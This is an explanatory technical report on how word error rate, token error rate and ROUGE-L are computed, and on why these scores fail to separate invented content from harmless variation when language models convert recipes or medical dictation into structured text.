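# Word error rate, ROUGE-L and token error rate as measures of hallucination in text transformed by language models

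## What counts as hallucination when a model transforms a text?

People often use large language models to turn one text into another, such as a recipe into markup that an app can read, a dictation into a structured report, or a raw speech transcript into a corrected one. Sometimes the output contains something that was not in the original, which is usually called hallucination. To estimate how often this happens, evaluators tend to compare the output with a version prepared by a person and compute a score from the differences, such as word error rate, ROUGE-L or token error rate. These scores all measure how similar two strings of words are, so their usefulness for measuring hallucination depends first on what counts as hallucination.

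The source is the text a model is given to transform, and the output is the text it produces. The reference is a separate text, usually written by a person, that evaluators treat as the correct result and compare with the output. An output can match the reference but differ greatly from the source, or the reverse, though the two kinds of match are easy to confuse. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles against the articles. The references were the journalists' own summaries, and in 76.9% of them all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article.

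A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one that is harder to measure. People use an error rate against a reference as a proxy for hallucination when they take a low rate as a sign that the model invented little.

### How conversion differs from answering questions

Recipes are the simplest case. In *The Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Transforming Unstructured Text* (Brach, Košťál and Ries, 2025), models rewrote plain recipes in Cooklang, a markup language for cooking. Most of the wording stays in place, and the model has to add symbols so that software can identify the ingredients, pots and cooking times.

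Structured medical reporting requires more rearrangement, because the model has to pick findings out of running prose and put each one in its proper field. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers a closely related task, summarizing reports on thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a blood clot, in stroke patients. Four models had hallucination rates of 23 to 25%. One model described an artery that the report never mentioned, and in another case a successful intervention was described as unsuccessful. About three quarters of all the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body or the wrong vessel.

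Hallucination is hard to define in transcript correction because the model has to change its source to do the job. Radiologists dictate many of their reports, and *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* lists unreliable speech recognition as one cause of the errors in them. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, four models were prompted to correct words that speech recognition might have gotten wrong, along with transposed numbers and wrong units. Replacing such a word is a fair correction if the rest of the sentence makes clear what it must have been. But changing a measurement because another value seems more usual is a guess, and a reader of the finished report can't tell it from a correction.

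In all these tasks, the source contains nearly everything the output may say. The exceptions are the symbols and headings that the target format supplies, and some unstated things that a careful reader can infer from the source. Open question answering has no such limit. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that any definition of hallucination depends on what counts as true, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. In summarization, the source document counts as true and outside knowledge may not override it, whereas answers to open questions are judged against the real world.

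Their example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might well call that a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might well not. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a clearer case, in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. A conversion tool should write 2001, because someone else can correct a wrong date only if the tool has left it unchanged.

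### Contradiction and addition

In text conversion, hallucination, or "ungrounded content", is content in the output that the source contradicts or does not support. An output is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. These definitions are close to the standard wording. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and treats faithfulness as its antonym.

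Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of one or more words that the document did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations. The researchers divided hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms from the document. For example, one system wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article described him only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, as when another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

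Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their definitions slightly. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Their examples from structured data resemble errors in format conversion. In one, a record lists a hotel's price range as moderate but the generated sentence has "high", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another sentence about the same hotel adds "in san diego", which is extrinsic because the record has no city.

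The two definitions classify most errors the same way, but they can differ on wrong numbers. If a recipe has 2 kg and the output has 3 kg, the output contradicts the source, so the error is intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. But the figure 3 appears nowhere in the source, so there is a decent case for calling the error extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' criterion. The contradiction test suits conversion better, because a checker can compare the two values without guessing where the model got its number.

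Some recent work defines intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data, and widens intrinsic hallucination to include anything that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Both the hotel's price and its invented city would then be intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this scheme, while the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older, source-based one. The redefinition makes sense for chatbots that answer from memory. It is less useful for conversion because it puts every error of interest in a single class. This hides the practical difference that a contradicted value can be checked against its counterpart in the source, while an added value has no counterpart.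 This report therefore keeps the source-based definitions.

Added content counts as hallucination whether or not it is true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were erroneous, but they were willing to accept correct additions that improved a summary. Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance is very low for summarization and for text generated from data, and higher for open-ended dialogue. Format conversion surely belongs at the strict end, because someone who asks for their recipe in markup has not asked for changes to the recipe itself.

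### Errors that are not hallucinations

An omission is source content missing from the output. A format error breaks the rules of the target format. Legitimate variation is a difference from the reference that leaves the output correct and faithful, though a string comparison will usually count it as an error.

Some papers draw these distinctions differently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, counts the omission of crucial details as intrinsic hallucination, and the review *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* counts the omission of essential information as hallucination. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy built for training hallucination detectors, classifies a breach of format requirements as faithfulness hallucination. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized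 hallucination benchmarking*, correctly note that the field has no single operational definition.

The broad usage is reasonable in medicine, where a missing finding can hurt a patient as much as a false one. But it is poorly suited to testing whether a score detects invented content. If dropped sentences and missing brackets also count as hallucination, almost any score that responds to errors will look like a hallucination score.

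The classes apply to what the output means, regardless of the edit that produced it. If a model deletes "no" from "no fracture" in a report, the new text means that there is a fracture. Although the edit only removes a word, it counts as a hallucination because the result contradicts the source.

### Why evaluators compare strings

Sorting errors this way is expensive because a person has to read both texts. Maynez and colleagues could afford to judge summaries of only 500 of the 11,334 articles in their test set. With five summaries per article and three annotators per summary, that took 7,500 readings, after two pilot studies to train the annotators. The annotators still did not fully agree. Their word-by-word labels had a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

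A string metric avoids nearly all of that. Once somebody has written the references, a short program can score thousands of outputs in moments without annotators, and it gives the same number every time. Developers can run it again after every change to a prompt or a model. Norman and colleagues argue that hallucination benchmarks should be repeatable in this way, but they also concluded from their case study in medicine and politics that measurements lack validity when experts are absent from the early stages of building the data. Repeatability is useful, but it doesn't show that a metric measures hallucination.

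### A recipe and six outputs

One short recipe step illustrates the classes. The texts are in lower case without punctuation, so that they differ only in words and markup.

Source: `boil 2 kg of potatoes in a pot for 20 minutes`

Reference: `boil @potatoes{2%kg} in a #pot for ~{20%minutes}`

In Cooklang, `@` marks an ingredient, `#` marks a piece of cookware and `~` marks a timer. Braces after the name hold the amount, with `%` between quantity and unit, so `@potatoes{2%kg}` means two kilograms of potatoes. Here are six outputs that a model might plausibly produce, each classified by hand against the source.

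| Output | Text | Classification | Ungrounded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `boil @potatoes{2%kg} in a #pot{} for ~{20%minutes}` | legitimate variation | no |
| B | `boil @potatoes{3%kg} in a #pot for ~{20%minutes}` | contradiction (intrinsic) | yes |
| C | `in a #pot boil @potatoes{2%kg} for ~{20%minutes}` | legitimate variation | no |
| D | `boil @potatoes{2%kg} in a #pot for ~{20%minutes} season with @salt` | addition (extrinsic) | yes |
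| E | `boil @potatoes{2%kg} in a #pot` | omission | no |
| F | `boil potatoes 2 kg in a pot for 20 minutes` | format error | no |

Output A differs from the reference by an empty pair of braces. The Cooklang specification requires braces only for names of several words, as in `#potato masher{}`, yet the same page has both `#pot` and `#oven{}`. The project's guidelines for language models also mix the two, with `#cookware{}` as the general form and a bare `#pot` in the example. Both forms are treated alike in the tests that Van Doren (2022) wrote for a Cooklang parser, a program that turns the markup into data, where `#pot` and `#stock pot{}` are each parsed as one piece of cookware. Output C moves a phrase to the front without changing anything a cook would notice.

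Real recipes vary in this way too. A pancake recipe among Cooklang's official examples marks the bowl and a fifteen-minute rest, but leaves the blender and a cooking time of "1 to 2 minutes" as ordinary text. Another careful person could have marked all four, and a model that did so would differ from the reference without making a mistake.

B is the dangerous one because it is valid Cooklang and reads naturally, but an app that builds a shopping list from it will have the user buy an extra kilogram of potatoes. D is sensible cooking advice, but the source has no salt in it. On a strict reading of Liu and colleagues, D might not count as a hallucination, since they include only false claims and mark claims that nobody can evaluate as "unknown". However, their summarization example treats the source as a complete account of events. A recipe should be read the same way when the task is to convert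 it, so an output that makes salt part of the recipe is false.

E loses the timer, which could spoil the meal, but everything left in it comes from the source. F keeps all the content but has no markup. Van Doren's tests include a similar unmarked step, "Heat 5L of water", which the parser accepts as plain text with no ingredient in it, so an app would load F without an error and show an empty ingredient list. F would count as a hallucination under the definition in *HAD*, and E could count as one under Cossio's. Only B and D contain anything that the source doesn't support.

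## How are word error rate and token error rate computed?

Word error rate (WER) comes from speech recognition, where engineers use it to compare an automatic transcript with a careful human one. It works on any pair of texts, though. *Clinical Dialogue Transcription Error Correction using Seq2Seq Models* (2022) applies it to models that correct the text of medical conversations, and Brach and colleagues applied it to recipes. A program finds the smallest number of word changes that turn the reference into the output, then divides by the length of the reference:

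$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of substitutions, where the output has a different word from the reference. D is the number of deletions, where the output is missing a word from the reference, and I is the number of insertions, where the output has an extra word. N is the number of words in the reference.

### Edit distance

The sum S + D + I is the edit distance between the two texts, also known as the Levenshtein distance. There are far too many ways of turning one text into another for a program to try them all, so it solves the problem for the beginnings of the two texts and works forward. Let d(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, and turning nothing into j words takes j insertions, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. In all other cases

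$$d(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} d(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(deletion)} \\ d(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insertion)} \\ d(i-1,\,j-1) + \delta & \text{(match or substitution)} \end{cases}$$

where δ is 0 if word i of the reference is identical to word j of the output, and 1 if it isn't. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki prove this by looking at the last step of an optimal series of edits. The last step has to be one of these three, and the steps before it must themselves be optimal, because a cheaper beginning would make the whole series cheaper.

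Here is the filled table for the end of the recipe step. The rows are the last three tokens of the reference, and the columns are the last four tokens of output F, the one without markup.

| | (nothing) | `pot` | `for` | `20` | `minutes` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `#pot` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `for` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `~{20%minutes}` | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

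The bottom right cell gives the minimum number of edits, which is three. One is a substitution for the pot. The other two are a substitution and an insertion, which turn the single token `~{20%minutes}` into `20` and `minutes`. The total is the same whichever of these two tokens is counted as the insertion.

Ties like this are common. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) compares the words "string" and "align" letter by letter and finds ten different alignments, all with five edits. One has two deletions, two substitutions and an insertion, while another has four substitutions, a deletion and no insertions. The edit distance is the same for all ten, but the number of insertions can depend on which alignment is chosen, which makes it hard to treat insertions as a count of invented words.

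### Scoring the six outputs

A program also needs a rule for splitting text into tokens. According to *Beyond Levenshtein* (2024), the usual rule for WER is to split at spaces and line breaks. The reference `boil @potatoes{2%kg} in a #pot for ~{20%minutes}` then has seven tokens, so N = 7.

| Output | What differs | Ungrounded content | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty braces after the pot | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
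| B | 3 kg instead of 2 kg | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| C | phrase moved to the front | no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| D | added salt | yes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3/7 = 0.429 |
| E | missing timer | no | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| F | no markup | no | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6/7 = 0.857 |

A, which is harmless, and B, which is wrong, tie for the best score because each differs from the reference by one token, and the calculation doesn't measure what that difference means to a cook. C is entirely faithful but scores worse than D, which has an invented ingredient. No threshold can sort these outputs correctly, because any threshold that accepts A also accepts B, and any threshold that rejects D also rejects C and F.

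Every edit counts the same, mostly because equal weights require no judgement about meaning. But equal weights can hide large differences in how much the errors matter. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026), a survey of systems that transmit data as tokens, describes an experiment with three sets of speech transcripts that all had a WER of 7.44% but differed in which words were wrong. When software searched them for names, its F1 score (which combines the share of names it found with the share of its finds that were right) ranged from 0.590 to 0.846.

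The survey suggests weighting each error by how much the rest of the sequence depends on that position and by how much the wrong token differs in meaning from the right one. This would probably help with the kilogram of potatoes example, but someone would first have to decide how much worse a wrong quantity is than an empty pair of braces, and the score would depend on that decision.

Even without such weights, the cost of an edit is not always one. *Minimum Edit Distance*, a set of teaching slides by Jurafsky, gives substitutions a cost of two, which would raise both A and B to 2/7 and tie them with E. Tools can also use one set of costs to align the texts and another to count the errors. In a question on a speech-recognition forum, *WSJ scoring + NIST compatibility*, Robertson (2020) describes the widely used scoring program sclite as aligning with costs of 3 for an insertion or deletion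 and 4 for a substitution. If so, sclite would choose three deletions and three insertions (cost 18) over five substitutions (cost 20), and would count six errors where the standard recurrence finds five. Such cases occur in bad output but are probably rare in good output.

### Scores above 1

WER has no upper limit, because an output can contain any number of insertions, so it isn't the percentage of words that are wrong. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives an example with the two-word reference "indeed ah" and a twelve-word output that mostly repeats "ay". Turning the reference into the output takes one substitution and ten insertions, so the WER is 11/2 = 5.5.

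A WER above 1 means that the output is longer than the reference. The edit distance can never exceed the length of the longer text, since a program can always substitute word for word and then insert or delete the remainder. But a WER above 1 doesn't mean that the extra words are false. Suppose a model returns the seven-word reference recipe exactly, but begins with "here is your recipe converted to cooklang format". The eight added words give a WER of 8/7 = 1.143, while an empty output would score exactly 1.

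### One number for many texts

Published error rates usually cover a whole test set and can be computed in two ways. Pooling divides the total number of edits in all the texts by the total length of the references. Averaging per text computes a rate for each text and takes the mean, which gives short and long texts equal weight, as Moe and Roald point out.

Pooling the edits across texts can give a very different result from averaging the rate per text. Suppose a test set contains output F, with 6 edits on 7 tokens, and a longer recipe with 3 edits on 93 tokens. The pooled rate is 9/100 = 0.09, while the per-text average is (0.857 + 0.032)/2 = 0.445. *ASR Metrics*, a slide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "Mean Story Word Error Rate" separately from WER. Many papers don't make this distinction. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) pools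 and Brach and colleagues average per text, but both call the result WER.

Pooling and averaging are both valid. Pooling gives the number of edits per reference word, which suits estimating total correction work. Averaging gives the typical score of a text, but a few short texts with long, rambling outputs can dominate the average.

### Translation edit rate

C scores poorly because WER counts each moved word as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, so moving a two-word phrase counts as four edits. The problem is larger in machine translation, because good translators often put phrases in different orders.

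Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, dealt with this by adding a fourth kind of edit, the shift, which moves a block of consecutive words to another place in the output. A shift counts as one edit, however long the block is and however far it moves. Translation edit rate, or TER, is the smallest number of edits that makes the output match a reference, divided by the reference length. If there are several references, TER is the number of edits to the closest one divided by the average length of them all. Snover and colleagues concede that counting every shift as one edit is "somewhat arbitrary".

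Their example has a thirteen-word reference, "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The output is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". One shift moves "this week", two substitutions change "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia", and one insertion adds "American". The error rate is therefore 4/13, or 31%. Without the shift, the output needs at least six edits, which raises the rate to 46%.

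Snover and colleagues count the missing "American" as an insertion because they edit the output to match the reference. In the WER formula above, the reference is edited to match the output, so the same missing word is a deletion. The total number of edits is the same, but a reader who takes insertions in Snover and colleagues' count as a sign of added content would mistake omissions for additions.

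Finding the best combination of shifts is an NP-complete problem, meaning that nobody knew a method that stays fast as texts grow. The program therefore searches greedily:

1. It computes the ordinary edit distance between the output and the reference.
2. It tries the allowed shifts and picks the one that lowers this distance most. The moved words must exactly match the reference words at their destination, and neither the old nor the new position may already be correctly aligned.
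3. If the shift lowers the distance by at least one, the program applies it, adds one to the count and repeats the search.
4. When no shift helps any more, it adds the remaining edit distance to the number of shifts.

For C, the distance starts at 4. Moving `boil @potatoes{2%kg}` to the front brings it to 0, so one shift is the only edit and the rate is 1/7 = 0.143. The other five outputs keep their WER values because none has a block of correct tokens in the wrong place. Counting shifts corrects the comparison between C and D, but the faithful outputs A and C now both tie with B.

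The original program, documented in TERCOM's *Translation Error Rate (TER) 0.10.0*, shifts blocks by at most 50 words by default. If a model has moved a recipe step further than that, the move counts as roughly the same number of edits as it would in WER.

Snover and colleagues also measured how much of the rate came from the choice of reference. They asked annotators to write a new reference for each output that kept the meaning of the original references but was as close to the output as possible. Across two translation systems and 100 Arabic sentences, the average rate fell from 49.6% with four ordinary references to 33.5% with the new one. About a third of the apparent errors therefore seem to have been legitimate variation.

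### Why translation edit rate cannot exceed WER

With one reference and the same tokens, translation edit rate is never higher than WER. Let e₀ be the edit distance before any shift, which is the numerator of WER. Each shift that the program accepts costs 1 and lowers the distance by at least 1, so after k shifts the remaining distance is at most e₀ − k. The total number of edits is therefore

$$k + e_k \le k + (e_0 - k) = e_0$$

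and dividing both sides by the same N gives the result. The argument doesn't assume that the greedy search finds the best shifts. It holds for each text, so it also holds for a test set, as long as both scores are pooled or both are averaged per text.

Translation edit rate (TER) can exceed WER when there is more than one reference, because TER divides by the average reference length. Suppose an output is five edits away from the closer of two references, which has 10 tokens, and the other reference has 4. The average length is 7, so TER is 5/7 = 0.714, while WER against the longer reference alone is 0.5. TER can also exceed WER when the edit distances are not exact. TERCOM uses beam search, a shortcut that may miss the minimum when two texts are badly misaligned. Brach and colleagues report a TER above the WER for every model they tested. Unless one of these two exceptions applies, such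 a result for the same outputs means that the two rates were computed from different tokens or with different formulas.

### What "token error rate" can mean

"Token error rate" has no single definition, and it shares the abbreviation TER with translation edit rate. Brach and colleagues call the same score Token Error Rate, Translation Edit Rate and, once, term error rate. Their definition includes shifts, so it describes a translation edit rate over Cooklang elements. The confusion arose partly because the research programme that introduced translation edit rate called it "Translation Error Rate", a name Snover and colleagues described as regrettable.

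Token error rate most naturally means the WER formula applied to tokens of any kind. Moe and Roald define it this way, which makes WER and the character error rate special cases. But papers don't always change the name when they change the tokens. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* compares pieces of words and still calls the result WER.

Another definition compares the two sequences position by position and reports the fraction of positions that differ. *TONIC* (2026), a system for sending images over wireless links as tokens, uses

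$$\text{TER} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{\bar{t}_i \neq t_i\}$$

where t is the sequence sent, t̄ is the sequence after recovery, and L is the length of both. This makes sense for an image that always has 576 tokens. It can go badly wrong on text, where lengths vary. C differs from the reference in its first five positions and would score 5/7 = 0.714, worse than its WER. In D the first seven tokens all match, so a program that checked only the reference's seven positions would give the invented salt a perfect score of 0.

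TER can also stand for "Tokenization Error Rate", which doesn't measure errors in the output. *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) defines it as the number of extra tokens per word that a tokenizer produces. The paper's tokenizer splits the two words "edward mournfully" into five tokens ("ed", "ward", "mour", "n" and "fully"), so it produces three extra tokens.

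That split also shows why edit rates depend on the tokenizer. If a transcript lacks the word "mournfully", an ordinary WER counts one deletion, while an edit rate over these pieces counts three. In markup the effect is larger still. Here is the same error, 3 kg instead of 2 kg, on the phrase `@potatoes{2%kg}` alone:

| Splitting rule | Tokens in the reference phrase | Edits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
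| at spaces | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| at spaces and around every symbol | 7 | 1 | 0.143 |
| at every character | 15 | 1 | 0.067 |

Depending on the tokenization rule, one wrong digit gives the phrase an error rate of anywhere from 7% to 100%. A finer rule does not necessarily make the score a better guide to meaning. If symbols are separate tokens, the whole reference has 19 tokens. Output B, which is wrong, then has one edit and scores 0.053, while output A, which is harmless, has two extra braces and scores 0.105, twice B's error rate.

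### Comparing two published figures

To interpret a word error rate, a reader first needs to know which texts were compared. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) reports a "word edit rate (WER)" between a document and its revised version, with no separate reference. This rate measures how much of the original a reviewer has to check. A low value means that the model changed little, not that its output is close to a human reference.

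A paper should state whether its TER includes shifts, but some don't. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) uses translation edit rate but describes it only as the number of edits divided by the reference length, which also describes WER.

Naming the splitting rule may not be enough either, because tools differ in the details. Moe and Roald gave several scoring programs the two-line text "That was / close!", where the reference ended with an emoji that the output lacked. Two programs discarded the emoji and reported a WER of 0. Two others found one error in four tokens, or 0.25. A fifth, Jiwer, split only at spaces, so it treated "was" and "close!", which were separated by a line break, as one word and reported 0.333. On 378 pages of scanned historical documents, the programs' WER figures for identical texts ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. Part of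 that gap came from averaging per page and from an undocumented list of characters that one program treated as equal.

Case and punctuation can matter just as much. In Hugging Face's *Metric Card for TER*, two short sentences score 62.5 with capital letters counted, 57.1 after an extra normalization step, and 0 when the program ignores case and punctuation. These scores are percentages, so 62.5 means an error rate of 0.625. Snover and colleagues' original definition counts a wrong capital as an edit, but SacreBLEU, a common tool for scoring translations, ignores case by default. Removing punctuation from recipes is risky because it may also remove the markup.

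SacreBLEU prints each score with a short signature that lists the number of references, the treatment of case and punctuation, the tokenizer and the software version. Its developers strongly recommend publishing this signature. If a paper gives neither a signature nor its code, the safest way to compare its results with another paper's is to rescore both sets of outputs with one program, using the same references, settings and averaging method.

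## How is ROUGE-L computed, and what does it do with markup?

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a set of scores for evaluating summaries automatically. "Recall" here means how much of a reference summary's content the summary being scored covers. Lin wanted to rank summaries by coverage, not to find false statements in them. The survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) notes that automatic metrics do not capture faithfulness errors such as incorrect names and numbers. ROUGE-L is the score in this set that accounts for word order, and evaluators now use it on many texts that aren't summaries.

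### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence is what remains of a text when some tokens are dropped and the rest stay in order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest one that both contain, and the matching tokens don't have to be next to each other. Lin and Och (2004), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence*, define ROUGE-L for a reference of m tokens and an output of n tokens as

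$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

R is recall, the share of the reference that reappears in the output, and P is precision, the share of the output that matches the reference. F combines them, and β sets the weight of recall relative to precision.

A program finds the LCS with the same kind of table that is used for edit distance. Let c(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i reference tokens and the first j output tokens. If reference token i equals output token j, then c(i, j) = c(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise, c(i, j) is the larger of c(i−1, j) and c(i, j−1).

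Most software sets β to 1, and the formula then reduces to F = 2·LCS/(m + n). If a program may only insert and delete, it needs m + n − 2·LCS edits to turn the reference into the output, so

$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{m+n}$$

ROUGE-L is therefore an inverted edit rate, in which a higher score means fewer edits and each substitution counts as a deletion plus an insertion. It is unlikely to detect invented text that word error rate misses.

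Lin and Och illustrate the score with the reference "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which reverses who did what, still scores 0.5. The output "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the LCS can contain "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

These are the scores of the six recipe outputs, with tokens split at spaces and β = 1:

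| Output | What differs | Ungrounded content | LCS | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty braces after the pot | no | 6 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| B | 3 kg instead of 2 kg | yes | 6 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| C | phrase moved to the front | no | 5 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| D | added salt | yes | 7 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| E | missing timer | no | 5 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
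| F | no markup | no | 4 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.471 |

A and B tie again, for the same reason as before. C loses two correct tokens because they come after the pot instead of before it.

### Where an addition shows

D contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, and the invented salt lowers only its precision, to 0.7. E leaves out the timer but adds nothing, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.714. The F-score combines precision and recall, so D and E score only 0.01 apart even though one invents an ingredient and the other omits a timer.

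Recall never falls when a model adds tokens, because extra tokens can't shorten the common subsequence. Precision does fall, but it also falls for any harmless difference in wording. D's precision is 0.700 and the faithful output C's is 0.714, so precision alone wouldn't show that D contains the invention. The same addition also lowers the scores less in a longer text. If a model adds the same three tokens to an otherwise perfect recipe of 200 tokens, precision is 0.985 and the F-score is 0.993.

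The choice of β can change which of the two outputs ranks higher. Lin and Och set β to precision divided by recall, which pulls the score towards whichever of precision and recall is lower. In aac-metrics, a package for scoring audio captions, β defaults to 1.2 (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*).

| β | D (added salt) | E (missing timer) |
|---|---|---|
| precision ÷ recall | 0.777 | 0.791 |
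| 1 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 1.2 | 0.851 | 0.809 |
| very large (recall only) | 1.000 | 0.714 |

A developer choosing between two models by this score would pick the one that leaves things out if β = 1, but the one that makes things up if β = 1.2. Papers that report ROUGE-L often don't give β.

### Sentence-level and summary-level scores

Lin described two versions of ROUGE-L, which Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, the documentation of the widely used rouge-score package, calls `rougeL` and `rougeLsum`. The sentence-level version, `rougeL`, ignores line breaks and compares the two texts as single sequences. The summary-level version, `rougeLsum`, treats each line as a sentence and compares every reference line with every output line. A reference token counts as matched if it belongs to the LCS of its line and any output line. Together, the matched tokens form the union LCS.

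The summary-level version suits summaries, where two good writers may put the same facts in a different order. In a recipe it can hide serious errors. Suppose the reference has the lines "boil 2 eggs" and "chop 3 onions", and the output has "boil 3 eggs" and "chop 2 onions". For the first reference line, the program finds "boil" and "eggs" in the output's first line and "2" in its second. It matches the other reference line in the same way, so `rougeLsum` is 1.0 even though both quantities are wrong. The sentence-level score is 4/6 = 0.667.

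Papers don't always specify which version of ROUGE-L they use. For example, *Get To The Point*, a well-known summarization paper mentioned in Google's documentation, reports the summary-level score as "ROUGE-L".

Lin and Och also proposed two variants that handle word order differently. ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches. If a run of k matching tokens earns k² points, as in one of their examples, the harmless output A scores 0.639 and the wrong output B scores 0.728. B scores higher only because its wrong token is near the start and leaves a run of five matches, while A's extra braces split its matches into runs of four and two. ROUGE-S counts pairs of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are. It correctly scores C (0.714) above D (0.636), but it gives both A and B 0.714.

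### What the default tokenizer removes

All the scores so far come from splitting the text at spaces. *CrisiLangs*, a study of multilingual crisis warnings (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026), explains that the rouge-score package's default tokenizer instead lower-cases the text and keeps only Latin letters and digits. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* implements the same rule in one line, which replaces every run of characters other than a–z and 0–9 with a space.

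Other packages apply the same rule. A reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?* confirms that Hugging Face's popular ROUGE metric runs Google's code with its default tokenization. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* describes a separate implementation that aims to imitate rouge-score and also replaces non-alphanumeric characters with spaces.

Under this rule the Cooklang reference becomes `boil potatoes 2 kg in a pot for 20 minutes`, which has ten tokens. The table compares the resulting scores with those from a tokenizer that keeps every symbol as a separate token.

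| Output | Ungrounded content | ROUGE-L, default tokenizer | ROUGE-L, symbols kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty braces) | no | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| B (3 kg) | yes | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| C (moved phrase) | no | 0.700 | 0.789 |
| D (added salt) | yes | 0.870 | 0.905 |
| E (missing timer) | no | 0.824 | 0.774 |
| F (no markup) | no | 1.000 | 0.690 |

F has lost all its markup but still gets a perfect score. The task was to add markup, so a model could fail at it completely and score just as well. The unchanged source sentence, "boil 2 kg of potatoes in a pot for 20 minutes", scores 0.857 against the reference, higher than the correct conversion C.

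One advantage of the default rule here is that it removes the meaningless difference between `#pot` and `#pot{}`, so A now scores higher than B. But B and D, the two outputs with invented content, still score above the faithful output C and the incomplete output E. Keeping the symbols fixes F's score but brings A and B back to within 0.003 of each other.

Some of the deleted symbols carry meaning, so texts that contradict each other can get a perfect score. `{1/2%tsp}` and `{1-2%tsp}` both become `1 2 tsp`, so half a teaspoon of salt matches one to two teaspoons exactly. In a medical report, "<5 mm" and ">5 mm" both become `5 mm`. The micro sign is also deleted because it is not a Latin letter, so "5 µg" and "5 g" both become `5 g`, although one dose is a million times the other. No cut-off on the score could catch these errors, because the program deletes the symbols before it compares the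 texts.

### JSON, XML and other alphabets

JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, depends on braces, quotation marks, colons and commas. The default rule removes all of them, so an output with a missing brace can score 1.0 even though it is invalid JSON. An output with Python's `True` where JSON requires `true` can also score 1.0.

The order of the fields in a JSON object makes no difference to the data, but it does affect ROUGE-L. Take this reference:

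`{"name": "potatoes", "quantity": 2, "unit": "kg"}`

The default tokenizer turns the object into six tokens. If a model moves the name to the end, the score is 4/6 = 0.667, even though the data are the same. If it keeps the order but changes the quantity to 3, the score is higher, at 5/6 = 0.833. If the tokenizer splits at spaces instead, a correct output can score 0, because the same object written without spaces is a single token that matches nothing in the reference.

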